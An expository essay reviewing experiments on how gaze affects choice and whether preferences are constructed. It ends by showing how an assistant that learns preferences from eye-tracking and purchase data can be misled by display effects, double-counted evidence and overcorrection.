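Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had stronger opinions about the statements than the original ones. They therefore used a pilot survey to find 36 moral statements on which students split close to evenly. They mixed these with 36 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water, without checking how people divided on them. Their 56 participants gave these results:

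| | Moral statements | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that timed out | 23.6% | 64.9% |
| Target chosen, triggered trials only | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| Target chosen, timed-out trials only | 20.2% | 40.2% |
| Target chosen, all trials | 52.3% | 49.0% |

In the triggered trials alone, the prompt seems to work better for the other questions than for the moral statements. With every trial included, it has no effect on the other questions, but a small effect remains for the moral statements. That effect was significant in a simple test but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between statements (p = 0.087).

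Ghaffari and Fiedler had the same problem in 2018. Their participants could answer before the prompt and did so in 38% of trials, and another 19% timed out, so gaze triggered the prompt in only 43%. Falandays and colleagues describe a second experiment by Ghaffari and Fiedler in which the two answers appeared and disappeared to imitate how an earlier participant had looked at them. The target was the answer that the earlier participant had chosen. People chose the target 53% of the time on moral questions, and no trials had to be excluded, but the method had no effect on questions about making a sacrifice to help others.

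### Gambles near the point of indifference

Newell later returned to the method with Le Pelley, using a design that avoids the missing-trials problem. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) reports two experiments in which 217 students chose between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. Each option was a number in a circle, with a fully blue outline if the points were certain and a half-blue outline if the chance was 50%. Students could understand these options quickly, which matters when the screen may go blank after a second. Sui and colleagues had also reported that prompts can bias risky choices, but their gambles appeared in tables of several numbers. Le Pelley and Newell point out that people in that earlier study might have favoured one gamble simply because they hadn't had time to read the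 other.

The researchers kept the original trigger rule of 750 milliseconds on the target and 250 on the other option, with a limit of three seconds. But they changed the measure, adjusting the options until the person had no clear preference instead of counting how often people chose the target.

They did this with a staircase procedure. A student might start with a choice between a sure 60 points and a 50% chance of 120. If the student took the sure points, the next choice was between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 130. If the student took the gamble, the numbers moved the other way. The steps shrank from 10 points to 1 over 36 choices, so the series closed in on a pair of options the student found about equally good. Each student went through two such series, one in which the target was always the sure option and one in which it was always the gamble.

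The two series ended in different places, so the prompt did affect how cautious the students were, but only modestly. When the gamble was the target, the average student valued a sure 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 266. When the sure option was the target, the gamble's prize had to be 283, which is 17 points, or about 6%, larger. Both prizes are well above 200, the prize at which the gamble would pay 100 points on average, so the students were cautious in either case.

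The difference appeared in both experiments. In the first, with 62 students, the researchers mixed the two series, so a student might face a prompt favouring the gamble and then one favouring the sure option a few seconds later. A lasting change in a student's attitude to risk would have affected both series, so the effect must have arisen within individual choices. The second experiment, with 155 students, kept the series apart and paid real money for one randomly selected choice. Nearly a third of the students included in its analysis ended both series with exactly the same ratio between the options. Le Pelley and Newell think many of them remembered where they had finished the first series, since both began with the same numbers.

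The students clearly understood the task, since on trials with an obviously better option, they chose it at least 95% of the time on average. The researchers excluded nine students who did poorly on these trials, leaving 208, and kept every trial from the rest, whether or not gaze had triggered the prompt. The experiments used only two levels of risk and no losses, so they don't show how far the effect extends to other gambles.

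### Seen last, but not for longer

The trigger rule doesn't guarantee that people look at the target longer than at the other option. In the trials where gaze triggered the prompt, students had looked at each option for about 0.77 seconds. Over all trials, they had looked at the target for about 0.75 seconds and at the other option for about 0.93.

This happens because the prompt usually appears when the target reaches 750 milliseconds, so the target's total is nearly always close to that number. The other option's total can be anything from 250 milliseconds upwards. The rule does control where students look at the end of the trial. They were looking at the target in about 88% of trials when the options disappeared.

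The result therefore can't come from seeing the target for longer. This rules out mere exposure, the idea that people come to like whatever they see more of, and Shimojo's feedback loop, which also works through extra looking. The result is also hard to explain with the aDDM. In that model, a second spent looking at the pretzels moves the running total by the same average amount whether it comes first or last. If people spend equal time on both options and haven't yet reached a bound, the order of their looks shouldn't matter.

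Le Pelley and Newell can make the aDDM fit by assuming that after the last option disappeared, students kept gathering evidence for it. They could have done so, since they had as long as they liked to click after the prompt. But the researchers stopped recording gaze when the options vanished, so they couldn't check whether students kept looking at that side. Alternatively, evidence may fade, so that recent looks count more than earlier ones.

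### Does the prompt change a preference or catch it?

A simpler explanation is that looking has no influence on the choice. The prompt controls when people answer, not where they look. If people waver between two options and tend to look at whichever one they currently favour, a prompt that arrives while they are looking at the target will often arrive while they favour it.

Falandays and colleagues give the example of a diner who has given up veal for moral reasons but glances between the veal and the chicken on a menu. The waiter asks for the order while the diner is looking at the veal, and the diner orders it. The waiter's timing may well have determined the choice, but that doesn't show that looking at the word "veal" made the diner want it. The diner may have been looking at it because the temptation was strongest just then.

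Simple arithmetic shows that catching alone can produce a bias. Suppose someone is equally drawn to two answers, A and B. Each second, their leaning moves one step towards A or B, with equal probability. They look at whichever answer is ahead, and if there is a tie, they keep looking where they were. Looking has no effect on the leaning. If a computer always asks for their choice after three seconds, they will choose A half the time.

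Now suppose A is the target, so the computer prompts the person to choose as soon as they look at A, or after three seconds if they haven't. In half of all trials, the first step goes towards A and the prompt appears immediately. In another eighth, the first step goes towards B and the next two go towards A, which puts A ahead just as time runs out. Even counting the trials that timed out, the person chooses A in five out of eight, or 62.5%. Real eye movements follow a person's leaning much more loosely than in this example, but the effects in real experiments are also much smaller.

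The data from Pärnamets and colleagues are compatible with catching. In their first experiment, the computer prompted people to choose as soon as they had looked at either answer for 750 milliseconds and the other for 250, without picking a target in advance. People chose the answer they had looked at longer 59.6% of the time, which shows only that gaze and choice are correlated. In the second experiment, the computer picked the target at random, and the figure was almost the same, 58.2%.

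Le Pelley and Newell describe their finding as a "systematic, causal influence of gaze on the formation of risk preference", but the experiments don't show that looking changed the students' preferences. Because the computer assigned the targets, the rule for timing the prompt must have caused the difference between the two series. The finding also counts against completely fixed preferences, since a student who steadily preferred the gamble would say so whenever the question came. So the students' preferences seem to have been unsettled near the point of indifference.

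The simulation by Falandays and colleagues can't settle this either. Their simulated person gives half weight to the option they aren't looking at (θ = 0.5), so looking influences preference. They also tend to look longer at the option they currently prefer, until their attention fades and moves away, so preference influences looking. The simulation chose the target in 56% of trials when the options were equally good and 52% when one was much better, roughly matching the human figures of 52% and 49%. But either influence could produce the bias towards the target. Setting θ to 1 would show how much bias comes from catching alone. Keeping θ at 0.5 but letting the eyes move at random would show what looking contributes.

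To test whether looking influences choice or only follows preference, an experimenter has to move people's eyes at random and ask the question at a time that doesn't depend on their gaze. Suppose the pretzels and the chocolate are both on the screen, and at an unpredictable moment a flash draws the eyes to one of them, chosen at random. The question always comes half a second later. People should choose the flashed snack more often if looking feeds into the decision, but the flash should make no difference if gaze only follows preference. The same people could also answer prompts triggered by their own spontaneous looks. Any extra bias toward the snack they were looking at would measure the effect of catching them when they already leaned toward it.

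The red dot in the pond experiment comes close to this, although it flashed before the options appeared and people answered whenever they were ready. Ghaffari and Fiedler's replayed displays come closer, because a recording can't respond to what the viewer is thinking. Fixing the viewing times also rules out post-decision gaze as the cause of any bias, since people can't spend extra time on an option they have already chosen. Such experiments are therefore better evidence that looking itself can affect a choice than experiments that use prompts.

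### How large are the effects?

*A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) combined 18 published and unpublished articles on experiments that manipulated attention. On average, people chose the target 53.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if attention had no effect. The 2022 journal version separates the experiments by method.

| What the experimenters controlled | Target chosen | 95% confidence interval |
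|---|---|---|
| Total exposure time | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% |
| Location of the last look | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% |
| Location of the first look | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% |

There were signs of slight publication bias, and correcting for it made the effects a little smaller. Since prompts work by controlling the last look, the catching explanation could account for some of the effect in the second row, but it can't account for the effect in the first. The reversal that Frömer and colleagues found suggests that the 54.1% is an average over different cases, and that it would have been different if the experiments had used better or worse options.

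In the original snack experiment, students who more often looked left first also tended to choose the left-hand snack. As the third row shows, experiments that control the first look do not find that it has a strong effect of its own. This makes it more likely that those students simply had a general bias to the left.

Effects of two to four percentage points are much smaller than those that fitted models imply, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. In the worked example with θ at 0.3, raising the pretzels' gaze share from 0.5 to 0.7 increased their chance of being chosen by 31 points.

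The meta-analysis's 54.1% and Fisher's 2.3 points for food bundles use different baselines. If people choose the target 54.1% of the time, switching the target from the chocolate to the pretzels raises the pretzels' chances from 45.9% to 54.1%, or about eight points. Fisher's figure is already a difference between two targets, so on the meta-analysis's scale it would be only about 51.2%.

The experiments also change looking by different amounts. Le Pelley and Newell's prompts left the target with half the gaze or less, so the averaged aDDM formula predicts no shift towards it, and the effect they found can't be smaller than that. Showing one option for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300 changes looking much more, giving the first a gaze share of 0.75. For two snacks both rated 4, the formula then predicts that people will choose the longer-shown one 80% of the time if θ is 0.3, but only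 61% of the time if θ is 0.77, a value in the range that Eum and colleagues estimated. Shimojo's participants chose the longer-shown face 59% of the time. Faces don't have snack ratings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent gap between the predicted and observed effects depends on which estimate of θ one uses.

The worked example also uses two snacks that are close in value. An experiment that includes pairs with a clear favourite will find a smaller average effect, even if the model is right.

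Fisher's work on food bundles allows a fairer comparison. He fitted a model to a separate group of 34 people who had looked freely at similar bundles. In the best fit, an option counted for only 60% of its value while people were looking at the other one. He then used the fitted model and the actual viewing times to predict choices in the experiment that controlled looking. The predicted effect was in the right direction but notably larger than the real one.

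He gives three possible reasons. Forcing people to look in an unnatural sequence may weaken the effect of looking. Some people may have made up their minds before the long look. Or attention may depend on preference more than the model assumes, in which case fitting the model to free looking overstated the effect of gaze on choice. Only the third reason would mean the fitted θ is wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

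Pleskac and colleagues fitted their model to both free and controlled viewing. Among people choosing a pond to fish from, θ was 0.62 when they looked freely and 0.71 when the researchers set the viewing times. The discount remained when people couldn't control their viewing, which is hard to explain if gaze only follows preference. But the two conditions used different people and slightly different displays. The fish in the ponds also kept changing, so people missed information when they looked away, as they wouldn't with a bag of pretzels. For people who only judged the number of fish, θ under controlled viewing was 0.76, so most of the discount in this task may have come from what people could see and remember.

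## What counts as the preference to be inferred

Experiments that control where people look can shift their choices by a few percentage points. Such a shift distorts a preference only if the person already had one. If the wearer of the glasses had no settled preference between pretzels and chocolate until they had to pick, an assistant can't infer one from their earlier glances, however well it corrects for the display's effect on their gaze.

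### Read out or constructed

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, retells a joke about baseball umpires, who rule on whether each pitch is a ball or a strike. One umpire says he calls them as he sees them, and another says they aren't anything until he calls them. The first umpire believes that each pitch already is a ball or a strike and that he might misjudge it. If preferences are like that, they exist before anyone asks about them, and ratings, choices and glances are noisy measurements of them. Slovic sides with the second umpire, arguing that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects what they construct.

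His main evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered people pairs of bets like this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets gain nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They also stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the one with the big prize, as if they preferred it.

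Slovic's explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so setting one makes people weigh the prizes more heavily. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The question also changed what people looked at in Schkade and Johnson's study, which tracked how long they spent on each piece of information on a computer screen. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing the bets than while choosing between them.

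Economists tried hard to make the reversals disappear. The reversals persisted under larger stakes and tighter controls, but eventually disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic limits his conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it doesn't extend to a bag of pretzels.

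Other explanations of reversals still assume that preferences are stable. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who both chose between apartments and rated them. The researchers can explain the reversals by assuming that people weigh an apartment's features differently in the two tasks, while the underlying values stay the same.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, worked out what bets were worth to people from repeated choices between each bet and various sums of money. Measured this way, the usual preference reversals largely disappeared, but they returned strongly when the same people stated a value directly. We would expect this if people have a stable but noisy ordering of the bets and naming a price distorts it. But people's stated values were also fairly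 regular, so it is equally possible that people construct one ordering when they choose and another when they set prices.

It seems plausible that people already have values for familiar things before they choose between them. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, which draws on experiments with starlings, argues that an animal learns what an option is worth when it encounters that option by itself, so a later choice only requires comparing values the animal already has. Someone who has eaten plenty of pretzels and chocolate could choose between them in the same way.

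*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against this for snacks. Thirty people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, then made 210 choices between pairs. They chose the snack with the higher bid only 64% of the time. Inaccurate bids could explain that result, but when the same pair came up twice, people were also more likely to repeat their choice if the two trials were close together.

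The researchers then used a simple rule that changed a snack's value by 18 cents on average, raising it each time someone chose the snack and lowering it each time they rejected it. The rule predicted choices better than the bids did, and it worked better with the trials in their true order than in reverse. If the snacks' values had been fixed, the order shouldn't have mattered. The order effect also appeared in a second experiment, but not in one that alternated between asking people what they liked most and what they liked least.

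So people's values for snacks probably drift during a session, but that doesn't show that choosing creates them. The researchers suggest that a state of mind, such as a craving for salt, can affect several choices in a row. A craving like that could exist before the person sees the next pair.

### Does it matter when someone asks?

Le Pelley and Newell propose a test for fixed preferences. Someone who prefers a sure $100 to a 50% chance of $250 should say so whenever they are asked, provided they have had time to take in both options. Their students' answers did depend on the timing, but fixed preferences with noise could also produce that result.

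Suppose the wearer has a lasting preference for pretzels over chocolate worth half a point, but passing thoughts add or subtract a whole point with equal probability. The pretzels are then either ahead by 1.5 points or behind by 0.5. If the assistant could detect when the pretzels were behind and asked only then, the wearer would always say chocolate, although the lasting preference never changed. With a lasting preference of two points, the pretzels would always be ahead, so the timing wouldn't matter.

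People who think preferences form during the decision also expect the largest effects when someone likes the options almost equally. The opinion paper *Where do our preferences come from?* argues that people form a preference between equally liked items while deciding, and that looking at an item is critical to this. So finding that timing matters most when the options are close doesn't help decide between the two positions.

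Checking whether the effect lasts might help. The wearer should later return to their usual answer if the prompt merely caught a passing thought, but stick with the new one if answering created a preference. But this test works poorly for fluctuations that last for minutes. To explain the drifting snack values, Zylberberg and colleagues used an ordinary model of evidence accumulation with noise that carries over from one appearance of a snack to the next. In that model, noise and a changing preference differ mostly in how long the fluctuation lasts.

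An assistant may be able to avoid the issue by averaging over many choices if the noise is brief and unrelated to the display. But if people construct preferences to suit the situation, the average will depend on which situations the assistant happened to record.

Averaging can mislead even when the noise favours neither option, because the option someone chooses most often isn't always the one they usually prefer. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulate someone choosing between $5 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. This person is slightly cautious on average, but their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they sometimes make mistakes. They take the gamble 53% of the time. When they are boldest, the gamble looks much better than the sure $5, so they rarely choose the $5 by mistake. When they are most cautious, the gamble looks only a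 little worse, so they often take it by mistake.

### Looking that informs and looking that biases

Suppose the wearer reads the ingredients on the chocolate bar, sees that it contains nuts and takes the pretzels because of an allergy. Looking changed the choice by giving the wearer a reason. Now suppose the wearer takes the pretzels because a shop screen shows them with a brighter border. If someone pointed this out, the wearer would probably not accept the border as a reason to eat pretzels.

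This suggests a rough test for cases where looking changes a choice. Looking informs the choice if the person would accept the reason for the change on learning about it, and biases the choice if they wouldn't. The test doesn't require the preference to exist beforehand, since people can construct preferences for good or bad reasons.

A reminder about something people have been neglecting can improve a choice, but it can also draw their attention away from everything else. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025), participants chose between two abstract goods made up of parts that were each worth money. Conlon told some of them the value of one randomly selected part. Most already knew the value, and they knew that the selection was random. Even so, people's choices became 69% more responsive to that part and less responsive to the others.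 About three-quarters of the gain in attention came at the expense of the other parts.

Conlon also found that bad news about a good could raise demand for it. One good included a lottery that participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning, when the true figure was about 10%. Telling them the true odds raised demand for the good by 5.1 percentage points, while an almost identical message without the odds raised it by 9.1 points. The odds themselves therefore seem to have lowered demand by about four points, as expected, but drawing attention to the lottery more than offset this. An assistant that provides only true and relevant facts can thus still bias a choice through what it draws attention to.

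### The interrupted diner, the unnoticed snack and the acquired taste

In the example from Falandays and colleagues, the diner who had resolved not to eat veal ordered it because of when the waiter came. The diner wouldn't accept that timing as a reason to order veal, so it biased the choice.

The look at the veal is harder to classify. It may have reminded the diner how good veal tastes, which is a good reason to want it. But the diner knew that when they made the resolution, and decided that other things mattered more. They might say at the table that the taste was reason enough and change their mind the next morning, so the test's result depends on when someone applies it.

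Falandays and colleagues take the more radical view that in such cases the decision belongs to the person and their surroundings together. That may describe well how the order came about. But the diner made the resolution before sitting down, so an assistant that knew about it would have evidence that the diner's gaze at the table can't provide.

Now suppose the wearer took the pretzels, but would have taken the popcorn on the bottom shelf if they had noticed it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay) points out that choosing one product when another was available doesn't show that the person preferred it, because they may not have considered the other. Here, the wearer never looked at the popcorn, so looking at it neither informed nor biased the choice. If an eye tracker shows that the popcorn got no fixations, the assistant shouldn't record "pretzels over popcorn". It can't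 be sure the wearer missed the popcorn, though, because they may have recognised it from the corner of their eye and ruled it out.

The last case is a change in liking through mere exposure, an idea associated with the psychologist Robert Zajonc. For example, the wearer might find the seaweed crisps in their office kitchen unappealing at first, but after seeing them every day for a month, would quite like some.

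Looking may have informed them in that time. They may have learned, for instance, that their colleagues enjoy the crisps, or become more certain what the crisps are like, which is how Frömer and colleagues explain some effects of exposure. But perhaps they learned nothing relevant and just like the crisps more. They can't give a reason for that, but the same is true of many tastes, and a liking for pretzels may have started the same way.

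Here, unlike with the brighter border, I would say the wearer's preference has changed, because the new liking could outlast the display and make the crisps more enjoyable to eat. The assistant then has to decide whether the earlier or the later preference counts, which is awkward if the assistant chose what the wearer saw.

### Four possible targets

An assistant could aim to infer the rating a person gave before seeing the display. The display can't have influenced that rating, but the main problem is noise. Psychologists used to have people rate several items, choose between two they had rated equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the other's to fall, which looked like evidence that choosing changes preferences.

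Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that ratings of two items could move apart after a choice even if preferences never changed. Suppose the pretzels are really worth 6 to someone and the chocolate 4, but they carelessly rate both 5. They will probably choose the pretzels, and their next ratings will average 6 and 4. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complain that researchers went on publishing studies with this flaw.

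Averaging several ratings would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't remove the effect of how someone asks for them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Collecting more answers of either kind wouldn't show which figure was right.

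A researcher using the aDDM can estimate θ and calculate what a person would choose with a gaze share of 0.5, so choice under equal attention is a natural target. But equal time for each option doesn't mean equal attention to each of its features. In Conlon's experiment, a dollar from a coin and a dollar from a coloured box were worth the same. Yet people's choices implied that they valued boxes 31% as much as coins when the messages described a coin, and 147% as much when the messages described a box. Similarly, two displays could give the pretzels and the chocolate the same viewing time but favour different snacks, because one emphasises taste and the other salt.

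Considered judgement after full information fits the diner's case better. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, count decisions as bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this imagines a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would emerge without psychological interference. In their example, workers choosing a snack for delivery the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy, like a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day isn't a good reason to choose differently, but correcting for it doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

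Thoma (2020) replies that one approach, from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), survives this criticism. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This avoids guessing what an ideal reasoner would want, but it would settle few close calls. If someone picks pretzels over chocolate 99 times and chocolate once, neither ranks above the other unless there is a separate reason to discard the one choice of chocolate.

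Finally, the assistant could ask the person afterwards how satisfied they are. But choosing can itself change what people like. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* combined 43 studies designed to avoid the problem that Chen and Risen identified, and still found an effect. If people come to like whatever they end up with, an assistant could steer them to either snack and be told they were satisfied. It also wouldn't learn how much they would have enjoyed the other one.

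These targets will often agree, especially when someone much prefers one option. They come apart in the harder cases:

| Target | Diner | Unnoticed popcorn | Seaweed crisps after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rating | Veal, if the rating was for taste | Popcorn | Something else |
| Choice under equal attention | Could be either | Popcorn | Crisps |
| Considered judgement | Chicken | Popcorn | Depends on whether the wearer endorses the new taste |
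| Satisfaction afterwards | Depends on when someone asks | Possibly happy with the pretzels | Crisps |

Looking equally at two snacks today doesn't undo a month of exposure, so it doesn't restore the wearer's original view of the crisps. It also doesn't protect the diner's resolution, because an assistant that perfectly corrected for gaze at the table could still recommend the veal.

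## How learning from gaze and choice goes wrong

Once an assistant has a target, it still has to reach it from recordings of where the wearer looked and what they took. Suppose it wants to know what the wearer would choose if they gave both snacks equal attention. The case against reading this straight off the recordings has four premises:

1. The assistant wants to know how much the wearer values each snack.
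2. Where the wearer looks depends on the display as well as on value.
3. Where the wearer looks affects what they choose.
4. After deciding, the wearer tends to look at the snack they have chosen.

If all four are true, gaze and choice each depend on things other than value, and on each other. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, call this a circularity, in which preferences drive attention and attention drives the choices that researchers use to infer preferences.

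### How strong the premises are

The best-supported claim is that the way options are displayed affects where people look. In *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making*, an option's position and size affected gaze about as much as how much people liked the option, or more.

The evidence that looking affects choice is good, but the effect may be small and may depend on the circumstances. Teoh's group asked people to accept or reject a proposed split of money between themselves and a stranger, where rejecting it gave each of them $50. In an online version with 200 participants, people clicked to reveal each amount, and in some trials the computer decided which amount they saw first. Under time pressure, they chose more selfishly when they had to start with their own amount. With more time, the order had no detectable effect.

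The same experiment is evidence that what people value affects where they look. People who were more generous when the computer set the order were also more likely to click on the stranger's amount first when they could choose the order. Clicks are not eye movements, but the researchers measured generosity and attention in separate trials, which avoids much of the circularity.

There is also good evidence that late gaze follows the decision. This probably doesn't explain the whole link between gaze and choice, but the argument only requires that it explain some of it. Someone who only wants to predict sales could reject the first premise, because it depends on one's purpose.

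Most of the problems below don't depend on whether the aDDM is right. If looking had no effect on choice (θ = 1), the display could no longer distort choices by directing gaze. But it would still affect dwell times, so an assistant that treated dwell time as liking would still be wrong. Late looks would still duplicate the information in the choice, and an assistant that corrected choices for the influence of gaze would be correcting for an effect that didn't exist.

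### When the display changes the choice

In the earlier worked example, the pretzels on the left are worth 4 to the wearer, the chocolate on the right is worth 5, and the display draws 70% of the wearer's gaze to the pretzels. If θ is 0.3, the wearer takes the pretzels 65% of the time.

Now suppose the assistant records only the choices and assumes the wearer looked at both snacks equally. Under the reward-model formula, a 65% rate of choosing the pretzels means they lead by 0.61. With equal looking, the aDDM multiplies every difference in value by 0.65, so the assistant divides 0.61 by 0.65 and concludes the pretzels are better by 0.94 points, when they are actually worse by 1.

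If θ is 0.9, the same calculation gives −0.81. The assistant correctly infers that the wearer prefers chocolate and only slightly underestimates how strong the preference is.

In general, if p is the gaze share of the left option, the assistant infers:

inferred lead of left = (L − R) + (1 − θ)/(1 + θ) × (2p − 1) × (L + R)

Everything after (L − R) is error. It disappears if the wearer really does look at both snacks equally or if θ is 1. It grows with the snacks' combined value, so the display causes larger errors when the wearer likes both a lot.

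With these snacks and 70% of gaze on the pretzels, the assistant ranks the snacks in the wrong order whenever θ is below about 0.57. Published estimates of θ are both above and below that value. At 0.77, near the middle of the range from the 2026 lottery experiments, the chocolate would seem to lead by 0.53 points, about half its real lead.

The experiments that control how long people look at each option suggest a smaller error. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, people chose the option they saw for longer 54.1% of the time. If two snacks were equally good, a reward model would therefore score the one seen for longer 0.16 points higher. That error wouldn't hide a one-point preference for chocolate, but it could reverse a preference between two snacks the wearer likes almost equally.

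Collecting more choices from the same display makes the assistant more certain of the wrong answer. With θ at 0.3, 100 choices would give an estimate of about 0.94 with a 95% margin of error of 0.63. With 10,000 choices, the estimate would be the same but the margin would shrink to 0.06.

### Random positions and fixed layouts

Randomizing positions helps a lot. Suppose the eye-catching spot gets 70% of the gaze, and the pretzels are in it half the time. With θ at 0.3, the wearer takes the pretzels 65% of the time when they are in that spot and 13% when they aren't, or 39% overall. An assistant that assumes the wearer looks at both options equally then infers that the pretzels are behind by 0.70 points. The order is right, but the estimated lead is still too small, because strong pushes from the display in both directions make the wearer's preference look weaker than it is.

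If the pretzels are always in the same place, the assistant can't separate their appeal from the effect of their position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove this for a kind of model that companies use to learn from clicks on search results and products. The model gives each item a score for its appeal and each position a score for how much it attracts clicks, then adds the two to predict the chance of a click. Suppose the pretzels are always in the first position and their total is 0.5. Their appeal could be 0.5 and the position's effect 0, or their appeal could be −1 and the position's effect 1.5. Both predict the same clicks, so no number of clicks could show which is right.

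Moving items around solves this, and not every item has to appear in every position. If the pretzels sometimes appear in positions one and two, and the chocolate in two and three, the comparisons link all three positions. Similar items can also link positions. If the pretzels never move but a nearly identical brand appears elsewhere, a model that scores snacks by their features can compare the two. This gets harder as the model uses more features, because fewer items are similar in all of them.

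Even then, the model can go wrong if it misdescribes how people behave. Hager and colleagues show that non-random placement can amplify the errors of a model that can't fit people's behaviour perfectly, though it does no further harm to one that can. In one of their simulations, a system ranked search results using 136 features, but the model learning from the clicks had only 100 of them. Its estimates of the position effects were biased, and the bias grew as the ranking became less random. Something similar could happen if a shop puts snacks at eye level because of sales figures that the assistant doesn't have. The assistant might then attribute some of the snacks' appeal to their position on the shelf.

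If the aDDM is right, a model with a fixed score for each position is wrong in this way, because the effect of gaze depends on how much the snacks are worth. With θ at 0.3, giving one snack 70% of the gaze adds 1.26 to its score if the two snacks' values sum to 9, but 2.24 if they sum to 16. A model that always subtracts 1.26 will leave the score almost a full point too high in the second case. With random placement, such errors sometimes raise and sometimes lower each snack's score. But if a shop usually gives its best-liked snack the better spot, they will usually raise that snack's score.

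A prominent default can also hide an option altogether. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, model a highlighted option as one that may get a person's attention and, if it does, may stop them from thinking of other options. Suppose a vending machine's screen always highlights pretzels, but the wearer would take the chocolate whenever they thought of it. They notice the highlight on 90% of visits, and on 70% of those visits they don't think of anything else. They will therefore buy pretzels on 63% of visits, and a reward model would score pretzels about half a point above chocolate. Data from more visits wouldn't correct this error.

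We can't infer anything about the wearer's preferences from their choices without assuming something about which options they consider. Cheung and colleagues point out that any pattern of choices fits any ranking of the options, because the wearer might have considered only the option they chose each time.

### Counting one decision twice

Wu and colleagues contrast eye movements with surveys and purchase histories, and describe gaze as a direct, continuous measure of attention. An assistant that has both gaze and purchase data might therefore treat the two as independent evidence of preference even when both reflect the same decision, as when the wearer looks at the pretzels because they have just decided to take them.

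Suppose the wearer takes their preferred snack 78% of the time, the rate at which students in the original experiment chose the higher-rated snack. If the assistant starts with no idea which snack they prefer and sees them take the pretzels, it should be 78% confident that they prefer pretzels. Suppose also that 80% of the time, the wearer looks last at the snack they take, whichever one they prefer. They will then look last at their preferred snack about 67% of the time.

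If the assistant treats the choice and the last look as independent clues, it multiplies their odds, 78 to 22 and 67 to 33. When the wearer looks last at the pretzels and takes them, the result is odds of about 7 to 1, or 88%, that they prefer pretzels. But once the choice is known, the last look adds no information about preference, so the correct probability is still 78%. The assistant will be wrong in 22% of such cases, rather than the 12% its estimate implies.

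Adding more gaze measures can make this worse. The last look also counts towards the number of visits and the gaze share in the final second. If these two measures only repeat the last look, but the assistant treats them as two more independent clues, its confidence will rise to 97%. This is a realistic concern because, in the AI-image experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the last look alone predicted choices about as well as all the gaze measures together.

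The assistant would make a similar mistake if it gave a reward model two comparisons for each decision, one based on the last look and one based on the purchase. A hundred decisions would become 200 comparisons, and the model's margin of error would shrink by roughly 30% without good reason. Randomizing the items' positions wouldn't help, because people look at what they have chosen wherever it is.

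Late gaze is still useful before the purchase, when it can help the assistant predict what the wearer will choose. Earlier gaze might also provide information after the purchase, such as how confident the wearer was.

### Correcting away a real preference

An assistant might try to use the aDDM to calculate what the wearer would have chosen if they had looked at the options equally. This correction works if the display directed the wearer's gaze and the assistant has the right value of θ. It can fail badly if the wearer looked at the pretzels because they liked them.

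Suppose the pretzels are worth 5 to the wearer and the chocolate 4, and looking has no effect on choice. Because the wearer likes the pretzels more, they look at them 70% of the time and choose them 73% of the time. Under the reward-model formula, the pretzels lead by 1, which is correct. But an assistant that assumes θ is 0.3 and the two values sum to 9 will attribute 1.26 points of that lead to gaze. After this correction, it divides the remaining −0.26 by 0.65 and wrongly concludes that the wearer prefers the chocolate by 0.4 points.

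Estimating θ from the wearer's own choices may not prevent this. The reanalysis in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* suggests that the aDDM may fit such a strong discount partly because it treats looks that follow the decision as looks that influence it. An assistant that fits the same model to its own recordings could overcorrect for the same reason.

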